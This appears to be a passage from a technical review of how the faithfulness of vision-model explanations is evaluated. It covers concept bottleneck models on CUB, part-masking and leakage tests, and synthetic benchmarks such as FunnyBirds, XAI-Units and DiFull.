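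Their labels make this likely. CUB has 312 yes-or-no attributes for each photograph, and a single crowdworker supplied each answer. The answers are noisy, since one worker may call a belly red and another rufous. Koh and colleagues therefore took a majority vote within each species. If more than half of the crows had "black wings", every crow got that label. They then kept only the 112 attributes that at least ten species had. Later researchers often kept this procedure. *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023), for example, adopts it because the original labels are "too noisy", but warns that it could make models less fair.

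The vote corrects many errors, but it also erases differences between photographs. If most pictures of pigeon guillemots have the label "red legs", a guillemot floating with its legs under water gets that label too. A brown female gets the males' colours if most photographs of her species show males. Koh and colleagues acknowledge these exceptions, and when they simulated a person correcting the model, they set the attributes of hidden parts to "absent" regardless of the species label. But they did not use this visibility information in training, so the model learned to predict "red legs" for the floating guillemot.

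### How a model can be accurate without looking at the legs

A program could recognise the species from the head alone and then copy that species' 112 attributes from a table. If it named 80% of the birds correctly, and its wrong guesses shared 85% of their attributes with the right species, its attribute accuracy would be 0.80 × 100% + 0.20 × 85% = 97%, about the same as that of Koh and colleagues' models. Those models may work differently, but attribute accuracy can't distinguish them from this program. When the program correctly answers "red legs", the explanation is a hidden failure, because the program never looked at the legs.

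Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, estimated how well a model would score if it reported only what each photograph shows. The crowdworkers' original answers matched the species-level labels for about 82% of photograph-attribute pairs, and for only 84% when the comparison was limited to answers that workers had marked as certain. An expert would probably score above 82%, because some of the disagreement comes from workers' mistakes. Still, a score of 97% suggests that the models predict many attributes that are typical of the species but not visible in the photograph.

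Saralajew and colleagues then tested where attribute predictions come from, using a network in which each score depends on a single patch of 33 by 33 pixels. This let them find the patch behind a score without a saliency map. They trained one version on species-level labels and another on the crowdworkers' answers for each photograph, giving less weight to uncertain answers. The table shows how often the patch was within about 34 pixels of the correct keypoint, in images 224 pixels wide.

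| Part that the attribute describes | Trained on species-level labels | Trained on per-photograph labels |
|---|---|---|
| Head and beak | 0.80 | 0.59 |
| Body | 0.18 | 0.46 |
| Wing | 0.21 | 0.39 |
| Tail | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| Leg | 0.03 | 0.04 |

With species-level labels, the network usually predicted body, wing and tail attributes from the head. This works because the labels depend only on the species, and the head is the best clue to the species. Per-photograph labels reduced the problem for the body and wings but made almost no difference for the legs, perhaps because legs are small and often at the edge of the bird.

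Using the better, per-photograph labels only in the test would not have revealed that the network trained on species-level labels looked in the wrong places. Measured against the per-photograph labels, that network was right 80.0% of the time, compared with 74.8% for the network trained on them.

### Tests with part locations

Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) had raised the problem earlier, using saliency maps, in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* In their examples, the map for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird and the map for "leg color" missed the leg. They showed maps for only a few birds and suspected that existing saliency methods might not suit these models.

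*On the Concept Trustworthiness in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Huang, Song and colleagues, 2024) turned this into a score by adapting the keypoint test for prototypes. The test makes a saliency map for each attribute, draws a 90 by 90 pixel box around the map's peak, and checks whether the box contains the part that the attribute describes. The score is the percentage of photographs that pass, averaged over the attributes. The standard concept bottleneck model scored between 11.7% and 26.2%, depending on the backbone. In one photograph, the map for "grey forehead" concentrated on the bird's underside, and removing the head lowered the predicted probability of a grey forehead only from 86.4% to 82.7%.

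A low score could come from the model or from the map. Huang and colleagues used Grad-CAM++, a variant of Grad-CAM, to map the older models, but for their own network, which scored between 42.4 and 70.5, they used maps built from its prototypes. Some of its lead may therefore come from the different mapping method. Removing the head, as in the grey forehead example, needs no map, so it avoids this problem.

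Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, ran this kind of test systematically. For each attribute j, they blacked out the part it describes and measured the change in its score:

relevant change = average over j of | gⱼ(x with part j hidden) − gⱼ(x) |

They then hid a part unrelated to the attribute and measured the change again. If a model predicts leg colour from the legs, hiding the legs should cause a much larger change than hiding an unrelated part. On CUB, the change was 0.113 for the relevant part, only slightly more than the 0.107 for an unrelated part.

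The same type of model did much better, with numbers of 0.500 and 0.052, on artificial pictures in which a triangle or a square appeared at each of several positions, independently of the others. This suggests that correlations between bird attributes cause much of the problem, since the model kept to the relevant region when the other regions contained no useful information. Even then it was not fully local, because Raman and colleagues could completely reverse its answers by using an optimiser to find the most damaging changes outside that region.

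They also give a bound that shows why correlated attributes make looking unnecessary. Suppose a model knows some of the attributes perfectly and has s clues to an unknown one. Each clue appears in at least a fraction β of the photographs and, when it appears, points to the right answer with probability at least 1 − α. Then some predictor can work from the clues alone with an error of at most

α + (1 − β)ˢ

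where the second term treats the clues as independent. With ten clues that each appear in 30% of photographs and are right 95% of the time, the bound is 0.05 + 0.7¹⁰, or about 0.08. A model could thus get leg colour right 92% of the time from the rest of the bird.

Hiding a part has the same weakness here as in the example of the cat's two eyes. If a model can infer red legs from both the head and the legs, its answer may not change when only the legs are hidden. The masking results therefore show that the models don't need the relevant part, but not that they ignore it.

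### Changing the attribute instead of hiding it

A picture of a blue jay with a yellow crown avoids this problem, because the crown and the rest of the bird point to different answers. In *SUB*, Bader, Girrbach and colleagues (2025) used an image generator to make 38,400 such pictures, covering 768 combinations of a species with an attribute it does not normally have. Volunteers recognised the new attribute in 94.0% of the pictures they checked.

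A standard concept bottleneck model with separately trained parts got 96.7% of attributes right on CUB but detected the new attribute in only 40.8% of the altered pictures. It still predicted the old one, such as the jay's blue crown, in 48.4% of them. A concept embedding model, which stores a list of numbers for each attribute in addition to its score, detected the new attribute most often, at 45.7%.

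Bader and colleagues describe all these results as worse than chance, which they put at 50%. That description is too harsh for models that simply answer "absent" more often. The concept embedding model correctly left out the old attribute 87.2% of the time, so it averaged 66% over the two tasks, well above chance. A model with a separate network for each attribute detected only 0.39% of the new attributes and never predicted an old one. It apparently answered "absent" almost every time, yet it scored 79.4% on CUB. It is a useful counterpart to the centre baseline because it shows how high a model can score with almost no use of the picture.

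Generated pictures may also confuse a model for reasons unrelated to the attribute, but their unfamiliarity alone would not explain why a model keeps predicting the blue crown that the jay no longer has. That error is good evidence that the model infers attributes from the species. Training on per-photograph labels reduced the error from 48.4% of pictures to 26.4%, but detection of the new attribute also fell, to 32.8%.

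Even correct attribute scores would not make the explanation faithful if the model used something else to choose the species. Saralajew and colleagues found signs of this in concept embedding models. When they blurred the part that an attribute describes, the attribute's score fell by only 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the predicted species changed in 19.4% of cases, which the attribute scores alone would not explain.

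### Whether the features of one part describe only that part

The tests so far examine finished attribute predictions. *Metonymy in vision models undermines attention-based interpretability* (Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) examines an earlier stage, when a network computes features for each part of the image. It studies vision transformers, which divide an image into small patches and represent each patch by a list of numbers, called features. Each layer mixes information between patches, so by the last layer the features at a bird's beak may also encode the colour of its legs. Similarly, a prototype network's grid cell at the beak can depend on the water behind the bird.

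Aniraj and colleagues call this metonymy, because one part of the object stands for the whole. To measure it, they compute each part's features in two ways. In late masking, the network processes the whole image, and they average the final features inside the part's mask. In early masking, they block parts from exchanging information at every layer, so each part's features can depend only on pixels inside its own mask.

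Ideally, the test would use hand-drawn masks of every part and direct knowledge of what the features encode, but Aniraj and colleagues use several substitutes that are easier to obtain.

| What the test needs | What stands in for it |
|---|---|
| The pixels of each part | Masks found by PDiscoFormer, a model that divides objects into parts without part labels |
| The name of each mask | How often bird keypoints fall inside it; for faces, visual inspection |
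| Detailed anatomy | 15 bird keypoints merged into 7 regions, and 5 face landmarks merged into 3 |
| The information in a part's features | How well a simple classifier predicts attributes from them |

The merged bird regions are the back, belly, breast, head, leg, tail and wing. The head includes the beak, crown, forehead, eyes, nape and throat, so the test can't detect information passing from the nape to the beak. For faces, the three merged points (eyes, nose and mouth) serve only to score the masks. The leakage test uses eight parts, including hair and ears, which the researchers matched to the masks by eye.

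### Part specificity

For each mask k, Aniraj and colleagues train a linear classifier to predict all the attributes from that mask's features. They measure its success on the attributes of a part g by mean average precision, mAP(k, g). This is the same area under the precision-recall curve as in PxAP, but computed over photographs instead of pixels and averaged over attributes. Part specificity is the advantage of the right masks over the wrong ones:

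PS(g) = (1/|K⁺|) · Σ mAP(k, g) over k in K⁺ − (1/|K⁻|) · Σ mAP(k, g) over k in K⁻

Here K⁺ is the set of masks that match part g, and K⁻ is the set of all other masks. The final score is the average over the parts. For example, if two head masks predict head attributes with precisions of 0.40 and 0.38, and a wing mask and a tail mask predict them with precisions of 0.36 and 0.34, the specificity for the head is 0.39 − 0.35 = 0.04.

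The table gives the results for four of the seven backbones that Aniraj and colleagues tested in both conditions.

| Backbone | Birds, late masking | Birds, early masking | Faces, late masking | Faces, early masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 | 0.019 | 0.070 | 0.036 | 0.266 |
| DINOv2 | 0.032 | 0.062 | 0.018 | 0.265 |
| CLIP | 0.025 | 0.062 | 0.040 | 0.272 |
| MAE | 0.033 | 0.040 | 0.061 | 0.241 |

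Isolating the parts raised specificity for all seven backbones, by 1.2 to 3.7 times on birds and about 4 to 15 times on faces. With late masking, the wrong part's features predicted an attribute almost as well as the right part's.

The early-masking scores on birds are also low. When the network sees just the pixels of one part, the right part is only 0.070 better than the wrong ones for DINOv3. Aniraj and colleagues say the difference between birds and faces comes from the attributes. The colour of a bird's head often predicts the colour of its wings, but wearing a hat is a poor predictor of smiling. The low scores on birds suggest that a model could predict many attributes of one part from the pixels of another, which fits the bound of Raman and colleagues.

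### Why the isolated condition is a good control

The late-masking specificity of 0.019 could, on its own, result from information leaking between parts, correlated attributes, poor masks from PDiscoFormer, or merged keypoints that gave some masks the wrong names. Early masking uses the same photographs, masks, names and attribute labels, so the last three problems affect both scores. The main difference is whether the parts can exchange information, so the rise from 0.019 to 0.070 with early masking is much better evidence of leakage than either number alone.

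Coarse labels can provide useful evidence in this shared-label control because it doesn't require them to be correct. If PDiscoFormer includes some of the breast in a head mask, it does so in both conditions. Such errors would probably shrink the measured gap by making the right and wrong masks more alike, and are less likely to create a consistent gap in all seven backbones.

I infer from the design that the control has a limit. Early masking also gives the network an unusual input, a part of a bird with no bird around it, which could weaken the features of some parts more than others and so change the score without any leakage. MAE learns by reconstructing images from a small fraction of their patches, so isolated parts should be closer to its training inputs, and it has the smallest gap on both birds and faces. Its gap on faces is still fourfold, so unfamiliar input is unlikely to be the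 whole explanation.

The outline of the head mask could also carry information about the rest of the bird, because PDiscoFormer processes the entire image before setting that outline. Early masking blocks the pixels outside the mask, but it cannot block information carried by the outline.

### Most predictive part overlap

Part specificity requires each attribute to belong to a fixed part. This doesn't work for chest X-rays, where signs of disease can appear in different places. For these, Aniraj and colleagues use radiologists' outlines, as in the brain tumour study, and a second measure called most predictive part overlap (MPPO). For each finding a, such as fluid around the lungs, they take the part k* whose features give the highest score for that finding. They then check whether its mask touches the radiologist's outline:

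MPPO(a) = (number of X-rays in Sₐ for which M(k*) ∩ M(a) is not empty) / |Sₐ|

Here Sₐ is the set of X-rays that show the finding, M(k*) is the mask of the chosen part, and M(a) is the outline. The final score is the average over ten findings.

For RAD-DINO, a backbone trained on chest X-rays, early masking raised the score from 0.53 to 0.62. More than half of this gain came from one finding, pneumothorax (air around a lung), whose score rose from 0.40 to 0.90. All the reported pneumothorax scores are multiples of 0.1, which suggests they come from only about ten X-rays. The score for lung lesions fell from 0.43 to 0.36.

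The larger gain came from a new two-stage model. The first stage finds the parts, and the second processes each part in isolation and predicts the findings. Aniraj and colleagues tried three kinds of mask in the second stage. Hard masks assign each patch to exactly one part. Soft masks let other parts contribute weakly. Straight-through masks are hard when the model makes a prediction, but training treats them as soft, so the model can learn that a larger mask would have helped.

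| Model | Part specificity, birds | Part specificity, faces | Overlap, chest X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single stage | 0.035 | 0.017 | 0.58 |
| Two stages, hard masks | 0.052 | 0.163 | 0.56 |
| Two stages, soft masks | 0.046 | 0.167 | 0.28 |
| Two stages, straight-through masks | 0.056 | 0.167 | 0.76 |

Aniraj and colleagues credit the rise in overlap from 0.58 to 0.76 to strict isolation, which they say forces the model to use the correct anatomy. But hard masks isolate the parts just as strictly when the model makes a prediction, and their overlap was 0.56, slightly below the single-stage model's. The straight-through model must have gained mainly from something else, most likely the masks it learned.

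The straight-through version produced the largest masks. Aniraj and colleagues report that its masks covered both lungs, while those from the other three versions often concentrated on the left lung and left out the right. A mask on the left lung can't overlap disease in the right one, whatever the model relied on.

Larger masks also pass more easily because a single shared pixel is enough. Suppose a radiologist outlines a 30 by 30 pixel area in an image 224 pixels wide, and the chosen part is a square near the centre. If the outlined area were placed at random, a part 60 pixels wide would touch it about 22% of the time, and a part 120 pixels wide about 60% of the time. A mask of the whole image would always pass. It is unknown how much of the rise to 0.76 comes from mask size, but the rule clearly favours the version with the largest masks.

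Part size could affect overlap even in the RAD-DINO comparison, where both conditions use the same masks. Once the parts are isolated, a large one contains more evidence than a small one, so it may get the highest score more often. Choosing a part at random, or always choosing the largest, would show how much overlap to expect from size alone. Another check would be to give the straight-through masks to a single-stage model. If its overlap also rose to about 0.76, the masks would explain the gain.

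MPPO also doesn't account for how much the chosen part contributed to the output. The two-stage model adds up the scores of all the parts, with weights that depend on the scores. If three parts score 2.0, 1.9 and 1.8, their weights are about 0.37, 0.33 and 0.30. MPPO covers only the first part, although the other two together contribute more.

The result of this test depends partly on whether the model uses the right medical evidence. A model might recognise pneumothorax from the chest drain that doctors insert to treat it. If the model correctly identified the region with the drain as its evidence, but that region lay outside the radiologist's outline, the test would wrongly count this as a failure. Isolating the parts in the second stage provides better evidence of faithfulness than the overlap score because it limits which pixels can affect each part's score, although other pixels can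 still affect it by influencing the masks.

Isolation lowers accuracy. On faces, mean average precision fell from 72.0 for the single-stage model to 63.5 for the second stage alone. On chest X-rays, the area under the ROC curve, a standard measure of diagnostic accuracy, fell from 87.6 to 81.0. Adding the first stage's predictions raised these to 73.9 and 88.4, but the first stage uses features from the whole image, so the combined prediction loses the guarantee that isolation provided. A user who wants that guarantee has to accept the lower accuracy, although Aniraj and colleagues conclude that users need not choose between accuracy and local reasoning.

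### Masks scored at a handful of points

Aniraj and colleagues also test whether the masks follow anatomy. They record which mask contains each keypoint and compare this grouping with the merged regions. One of their scores, the adjusted Rand index (ARI), measures how often the two groupings agree on whether a pair of keypoints belongs together. It corrects for chance, so random groupings score about 0 and identical ones score 100. With the straight-through model, the ARI rose from 50.3 to 73.9 on birds and from 49.5 to 97.5 on faces.

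Merging the keypoints affects these scores. In a side view of a bird, six keypoints on the head may be visible. A model that puts the beak, forehead and eye in one mask and the crown, nape and throat in another separates nine of the 15 possible pairs. All nine count as errors, although the division is anatomically reasonable. Aniraj and colleagues chose the merged regions to match the groups of attributes on which their model trains, and they acknowledge that this favours masks that follow those groups. PDiscoFormer, which does not train on the attributes, scored 47.8 on birds. On normalised mutual information, another measure of agreement between groupings, it was much closer to the straight-through model, scoring 69.4 compared with 70.9.

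Neither score depends on the pixels between the keypoints. A bird photograph has at most 15 keypoints, while a 224 by 224 image has 50,176 pixels. A wing mask could stop just past the wing's keypoint or spread over much of the back, and the scores would stay the same as long as no other keypoint changed masks. Faces have only three merged points, so even a score of 97.5 doesn't show whether the hair and ears were segmented well. The straight-through model sometimes segmented them badly.

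## Synthetic images with a known answer

It is hard to tell what a classifier relies on in ordinary photographs because many features occur together. A bird's head predicts the colour of its legs, and ducks usually appear with water. Researchers can avoid this problem by generating the images with a program. If the program picks the background at random and only the object's shape determines the label, the shape is the only feature the classifier can use to learn the label. The program can also produce an exact mask of each object without hand annotation, and a saliency map scores well if it marks the object.

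Whether such a score measures faithfulness depends on what exactly is known in advance.

### Planted, measured and handcrafted answers

Suppose a program draws red circles and blue squares, and a classifier learns to tell them apart.

The designer of a synthetic dataset may know that colour and shape both predict the label, but not which of them the classifier uses. Drawing the colours of both shapes at random from the same set leaves shape as the only one of the two that predicts the label, but the classifier may still rely on a single corner of the square rather than the whole shape.

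Researchers can measure what a trained classifier relies on by changing one thing in the picture and running the classifier again. If recolouring a circle blue changes the output to "square", the classifier relied on colour. This is a fact about the model, but only about its response to that change.

Researchers can know exactly how a model uses its inputs if they write the model themselves instead of training it. If they set the weights so that the output is twice the first input plus the third, they know that the second input has no effect. This explanation is exact, but no one would use such a model for real work.

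Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, distinguish between the truth about the data and the truth about the model, and they argue that explanations should match the model even when it relies on a misleading correlation. Researchers have sometimes relied on doubtful evidence that the two truths agree. *A novel approach to generate datasets with XAI ground truth* (2023) assigns an exact importance to every pixel and then checks these values with LIME, which fits a simple model to a classifier's outputs for many altered copies of an image. LIME's explanations were very similar to the assigned values, and the paper takes this as proof that the values are correct, even though LIME is one of the methods that such a benchmark is supposed to judge.

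A better test compares two models. *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* (2019) uses pictures of objects pasted onto scenes, each labeled by object and by scene. One model learns the object labels and another learns the scene labels. A faithful attribution method should give the object more importance for the first model than for the second. The test assumes only that the object matters more to the first model. A method that always marks the object would fail, because its maps would be the same for both models.

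### How FunnyBirds scores one picture

*FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) combines planted and measured answers. It contains 50,500 computer-drawn pictures of imaginary birds, 50,000 for training and 500 for testing. Every bird has the same body and five parts that vary: the beak (4 kinds), eyes (3), feet (4), tail (9) and wings (6). These make 2,592 possible combinations, and each of the 50 species is one of them, chosen at random. The viewpoint, lighting and background objects also vary. Without the five parts, a classifier can only guess the species, so the background does not help identify it.

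Because the birds are three-dimensional models, the program can remove a tail and redraw the scene with whatever was behind it, instead of covering the tail with a grey patch. A classifier trained only on whole birds might still give odd outputs for a tailless one, so Hesse and colleagues removed up to five parts at random from half of the training pictures. A tailless bird may fit several species, in which case the training labels mark all of them as correct.

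This training probably also makes the classifier use more of the bird. With parts assigned at random, the tail and wings alone would identify about 40% of the species, and the tail, wings and beak about 80%. A classifier trained on whole birds could therefore mostly ignore the feet and eyes. Removing the tail from many training images makes those parts more useful for telling species apart.

To evaluate a saliency map, the program draws the whole bird and records the classifier's raw score for the correct species. It then draws the bird five more times, leaving out a different part each time, and records how far the score drops. It also adds up the map's saliency within each part's mask. The numbers in this table are invented.

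| Part removed | Classifier's score | Drop | Saliency on the part (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.0 | – | – |
| Tail | 6.0 | 6.0 | 20 |
| Wings | 7.0 | 5.0 | 30 |
| Beak | 9.0 | 3.0 | 40 |
| Feet | 11.0 | 1.0 | 6 |
| Eyes | 11.5 | 0.5 | 4 |

The map puts the beak first and the tail third, while the drops put them the other way round. The rank correlation ρ between the two orders is 0.6. Hesse and colleagues rescale it to run from 0 to 1 and average over the N test pictures:

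single deletion = 1/2 + (1/2N) · Σ ρₙ

This picture scores 0.8, and a random order would score 0.5 on average.

The five other tests include a preservation check, which keeps only the parts that the explanation marks as important and tests whether the prediction stays the same, and a deletion check, which removes those parts and tests whether the prediction changes. Distractibility measures whether the explanation leaves out parts and background objects that hardly affect the score. Target sensitivity compares the maps for two other species that each share two parts with the bird.

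The remaining test uses a planted answer. It lists every set of parts that is enough to identify the species and compares the explanation with the set that matches it best. Suppose the tail and wings are one such set, and the beak, feet and eyes are another. An explanation that marks the tail and wings would get a perfect score even if the classifier relied on the beak, feet and eyes. The test would miss this failure, although single deletion could catch it.

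Hesse and colleagues tested 24 combinations of network and explanation method. On ResNet-50, the saliency methods scored between 0.53 and 0.59 on single deletion, barely better than a random order. One of these methods, a version of integrated gradients, scored 0.95 on the planted test but 0.53 on single deletion. Hesse and colleagues conclude that existing methods are fairly good at finding the important parts but poor at showing how important each one is.

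The measured drops are also an imperfect standard, because removing one part at a time misses redundant parts, such as the cat's two eyes. Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that their test assumes the model processes each part separately, which real networks may not do.

### A coding error and a different way of drawing prototypes

ProtoPNet, the prototype network, scored 0.24 on single deletion, the lowest of the methods the test applied to. Hesse and colleagues had drawn its explanations as boxes around the matched regions, filling each box with the prototype's highest similarity multiplied by its weight. Opłatek, Rymarczyk and Zieliński (2024), in *Revisiting FunnyBirds evaluation framework for prototypical parts networks*, objected that these boxes are too crude. In one of their examples, a box covered almost the whole bird, and the eyes received an importance of 333 when the correct value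 was 0. They instead multiplied each prototype's similarity map by its weight and summed the resulting maps.

They first reported that this change raised single deletion from 0.24 to 0.73. They then found an error in the original ProtoPNet code and published corrected results.

| Test | Boxes, as first published | Boxes, error fixed | Similarity maps, error fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single deletion | 0.24 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
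| Target sensitivity | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.64 |
| Distractibility | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| Planted sets of parts | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| Preservation check | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.84 |
| Deletion check | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.89 |

Fixing the code accounted for 0.51 of the 0.59 rise in single deletion. The original value of 0.24 should have looked suspicious, because it corresponds to a rank correlation of −0.52. ProtoPNet's explanations would have had to rank the parts roughly backwards, which is much worse than a random ranking. Hesse and colleagues had attributed the result to ProtoPNet's poor localisation and to its similarities making little sense to people, as earlier work had found.

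The similarity maps still moved ProtoPNet from the bottom of the list to the top, because their score of 0.83 is higher than any single deletion score in the original study. Results on the last three tests in the table got worse because the boxes had marked too many parts as important, and an explanation that keeps most of the bird usually preserves the prediction.

The two corrected columns describe the same network, so these differences come entirely from how the researchers drew the explanation. PixPNet's keypoint scores changed for the same reason. Opłatek and colleagues recommend similarity maps for all such benchmarks, and the single deletion result supports that recommendation. But developers should test boxes if those are the explanations their users will see.

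### Mosaics, and a network that cannot see the other tiles

Researchers can also get a known answer from ordinary photographs by arranging them in a grid. In the grid pointing game, four photographs of different classes form a two-by-two mosaic, and the tester requests a map for one of the classes. The class labels then serve as location labels, because the tester knows which tile contains the goldfish. The score for tile i is its share of the positive saliency:

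Lᵢ = positive saliency in tile i / positive saliency in the whole mosaic

This is the energy-based pointing game with a tile in place of a box. A map that gives every pixel the same value scores 0.25.

The classifier processes the whole mosaic, so the test can penalize a faithful map. *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* (Rao, Böhle and Schiele, 2022) shows a mosaic with two breeds of dog in opposite corners. The dogs share low-level features, so the second dog affects the score for the first dog's breed. A map that marks both dogs loses points, even though it may be faithful.

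Rao and colleagues therefore changed the network. In DiFull, the convolutional layers process each tile separately, and each tile has its own classification head, the final stage that turns features into class scores. The output for the top-left tile has no connection to the other three tiles, so it cannot depend on them. Any saliency on those tiles is therefore wrong, and researchers don't have to estimate what the model relied on. A milder version, DiPart, separates only the heads, so pixels just across the border can still affect a tile's output. *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023) also uses both designs.

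To make the test harder, Rao and colleagues put a second photograph of the top-left class in the bottom-right corner. Grad-CAM marked both. To see why, suppose one unit detects floppy ears and is equally active in two tiles that show dogs. The gradient for the top-left output is 4 in the top-left tile and 0 in the other three. Grad-CAM averages the gradient over the whole mosaic, which gives 1, and multiplies the unit's activity by 1 everywhere. It therefore highlights the second dog's ears as strongly as the first's, even though changing every pixel in the second dog's tile would not affect the top-left output.

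One such counterexample refutes the claim that Grad-CAM's maps always show what a network relied on, but it doesn't show that Grad-CAM makes this mistake on every network. An ordinary ResNet averages its last layer over the whole image, so the gradient at that layer is the same at every position. Grad-CAM's averaging of the gradient then loses nothing, and both dogs do contribute to the score.

Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it. All four gradient methods that Rao and colleagues tried were nearly perfect on DiFull, because the gradient for a disconnected tile is exactly zero. One of them, guided backpropagation, failed the random-weights check. A method can also mark the wrong things inside the correct tile, which Rao and colleagues state their test cannot detect. Separately, mosaic scores have to be consistent from one mosaic to the next.

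### Models written by hand

With a handcrafted model, researchers know how the whole input affects the output, not just which tiles cannot matter. For *XAI-Units*, Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) handcrafted small neural networks that each show one kind of behaviour, much as programmers write small tests for single functions. Most of these networks take ten numbers as input instead of an image. They also trained ordinary networks on the same data for comparison.

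The table gives the mean squared error between each method's scores and the known answer. In the "conflict" networks, one input can cancel the effect of another, as when a fever-reducing drug makes a patient's normal temperature uninformative. In the "meaningful zero" networks, an input of zero matters, as a heart rate of zero would.

| Method | Conflict, handcrafted | Conflict, trained | Meaningful zero, handcrafted | Meaningful zero, trained |
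|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input × gradient | 0.175 | 0.108 | 11.899 | 0.953 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.175 | 0.060 | 0.000 | 0.345 |
| Shapley value sampling | 0.055 | 0.068 | 0.000 | 0.218 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.470 | 0.574 | 0.000 | 0.301 |

The first method multiplies each input by its gradient, so it always gives an input of zero a score of zero, which explains its large error on meaningful zeros. Integrated gradients avoids this problem by adding up gradients along a path from a reference input to the actual one. The two Shapley methods estimate the average effect of adding an input to different combinations of the others.

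In the conflict results, both gradient methods did worse on the handcrafted networks than on the trained ones, which shows that a handcrafted model can exaggerate a method's fault. Lee and colleagues suggest that the handcrafted cancellation sets a single unit to zero, which blocks the gradient completely, while a trained network spreads the same behaviour over many units. The errors for trained networks are harder to interpret, though, because those networks did not learn the intended rule perfectly, so the planted answer may not match what they compute.

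The benchmark was most useful for finding a fault in the popular Captum library's version of DeepLIFT, another gradient-based method. In one handcrafted network, some inputs add the same amount to the score of every class, so they cannot affect the class probabilities. DeepLIFT should ignore these inputs, but Captum's version had an error of 62.9. When Lee and colleagues followed the recipe in the original DeepLIFT paper, the error fell to 0.000. Because they could rule out the model as the cause, they were able to trace the fault to the library.

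More than one explanation of a model can be correct, even when the model is completely understood. Suppose a model outputs 1 when two inputs are both on and 0 otherwise. Switching off either input lowers the output by 1, so each could receive a score of 1. A Shapley method would split the credit, giving each 0.5. Both descriptions are accurate, so anyone building a benchmark has to choose between them. Lee and colleagues chose to set inputs to a reference value, usually zero, so a method sometimes scores low on their tests only because it follows another convention.

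### When a trained network may not use what the designer planted

Lee and colleagues also made pictures of geometric shapes and dinosaurs on textured backgrounds, and trained two kinds of network on them. When every shape appeared equally often on every background, 94% to 96% of the saliency for the convolutional network fell on the shape, compared with only 68% to 71% for the vision transformer. The saliency methods might explain transformers badly, or the transformer, which was right only 82% of the time, might have relied partly on the background. The planted answer is not enough to tell which explanation is right, but putting the same shape on a new background and running the network again would help.

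In another version, certain shapes usually appeared on certain backgrounds. The share of saliency on the shape fell to about 50% for the convolutional network. Lee and colleagues interpret this as the network learning to use the background. If so, a faithful method should get a low score.

High accuracy solves part of this problem. For *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM*, Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues (2026) created six classes of images by drawing filled or empty circles, squares and triangles on crowded scenes from the *Where's Waldo?* books. All six classes share the same backgrounds, and the test images use backgrounds that the networks have never seen. The networks reached about 99% accuracy, so they must have used the shapes.

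But accuracy doesn't show that the networks used every pixel of a shape, and the answer key is correct only if they did. Domeniconi and colleagues compare each map with the shape's mask by cosine similarity, which is 1 for a map that marks the whole shape evenly. Suppose a network recognises filled triangles by their corners, and the corners make up a quarter of the triangle. A faithful map would mark only the corners, evenly, and score √0.25, or 0.5. That low score would come from an error in the answer key, and it could occur even though the background is useless and the network is almost always right.

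The difference between planted and measured answers may also have affected their main result. They used the shapes to compare several formulas meant for scoring maps on real photographs, where no answer is known. Their own formula, ARCC, combines a removal test called ROAD with two other measures, one of which penalises maps that cover much of the image. ARCC agreed most closely with the known answer on the shapes, but on FunnyBirds it did no better than ROAD alone. Many of the shapes are small, so a known answer made from their masks favours compact maps, as does ARCC's penalty. FunnyBirds relies more on how the model responds when parts are removed.

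### Measured answers for silhouettes, sequences and tables

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues extended the FunnyBirds procedure to other kinds of data. They turned the birds into black-and-white silhouettes, leaving out three species that differed from others only in colour. For sequences, they traced each silhouette's outline and recorded its distance from a central point. In both cases they removed one part at a time and used the change in the model's output as that part's importance. Their sequence classifier had a precision of only 0.64, but this doesn't invalidate the test, because the importance scores describe how the model behaved whether or not its predictions were correct.

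They scored six methods on the silhouettes in three ways. Similarity is the overlap between the map and the measured importances, where 1 is a perfect match. The area under the curve (AUC) measures how well the map separates important pixels from randomly chosen ones, where 0.5 is chance. Divergence measures how much the two distributions differ, so lower is better.

| Method | Similarity | AUC | Divergence |
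|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.380 | 0.510 | 1.905 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.380 | 0.555 | 1.895 |
| Gradient | 0.378 | 0.500 | 1.903 |
| RISE | 0.343 | 0.573 | 1.915 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.342 | 0.848 | 1.551 |
| LIME | 0.293 | 0.932 | 1.217 |

LIME ranks last by similarity and first by the other two measures, although all three use the same model, pictures and measured importances. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues attribute its high AUC to their setup, in which a separate program first divided the picture into regions that separated the bird from the empty background. KernelSHAP used the same regions and came second. The AUC therefore mostly measures whether a method finds the bird, even though the answer key came from the model.

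The best method also changed with the kind of data. RISE led on the sequences with a similarity of 0.522. On the tables of numbers, the plain gradient scored 0.980 and no other method exceeded 0.784. The researchers present this as evidence that no method is best for everything, but the choice of intervention probably explains much of the gradient's lead. They measured importance in the tables by lowering each number by one step out of a hundred, which is almost what a gradient measures, the effect of a very small change. Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT instead explain how the model's output differs from its output for an input of zero. The order might have changed if the researchers had set each number to zero.

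### Removal and unfamiliar pictures

FunnyBirds includes birds with missing parts in the training data so that such images are not unfamiliar to the model during the test. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2024), in *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models*, apply the same idea to real photographs. They divide each ImageNet photograph into 16 patches, remove one at a time, and compute the rank correlation between the saliency on each patch and the drop in the class score when that patch is removed. Before the test, they train the network further on photographs, half of which have one random patch missing.

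Removing the most damaging patch from each photograph reduced the original ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.1% to 41.9%. After the extra training, accuracy fell from 76.9% to 54.0%. The drop was about a third smaller, either because missing patches no longer disrupted the network's predictions or because it had learned to use other evidence.

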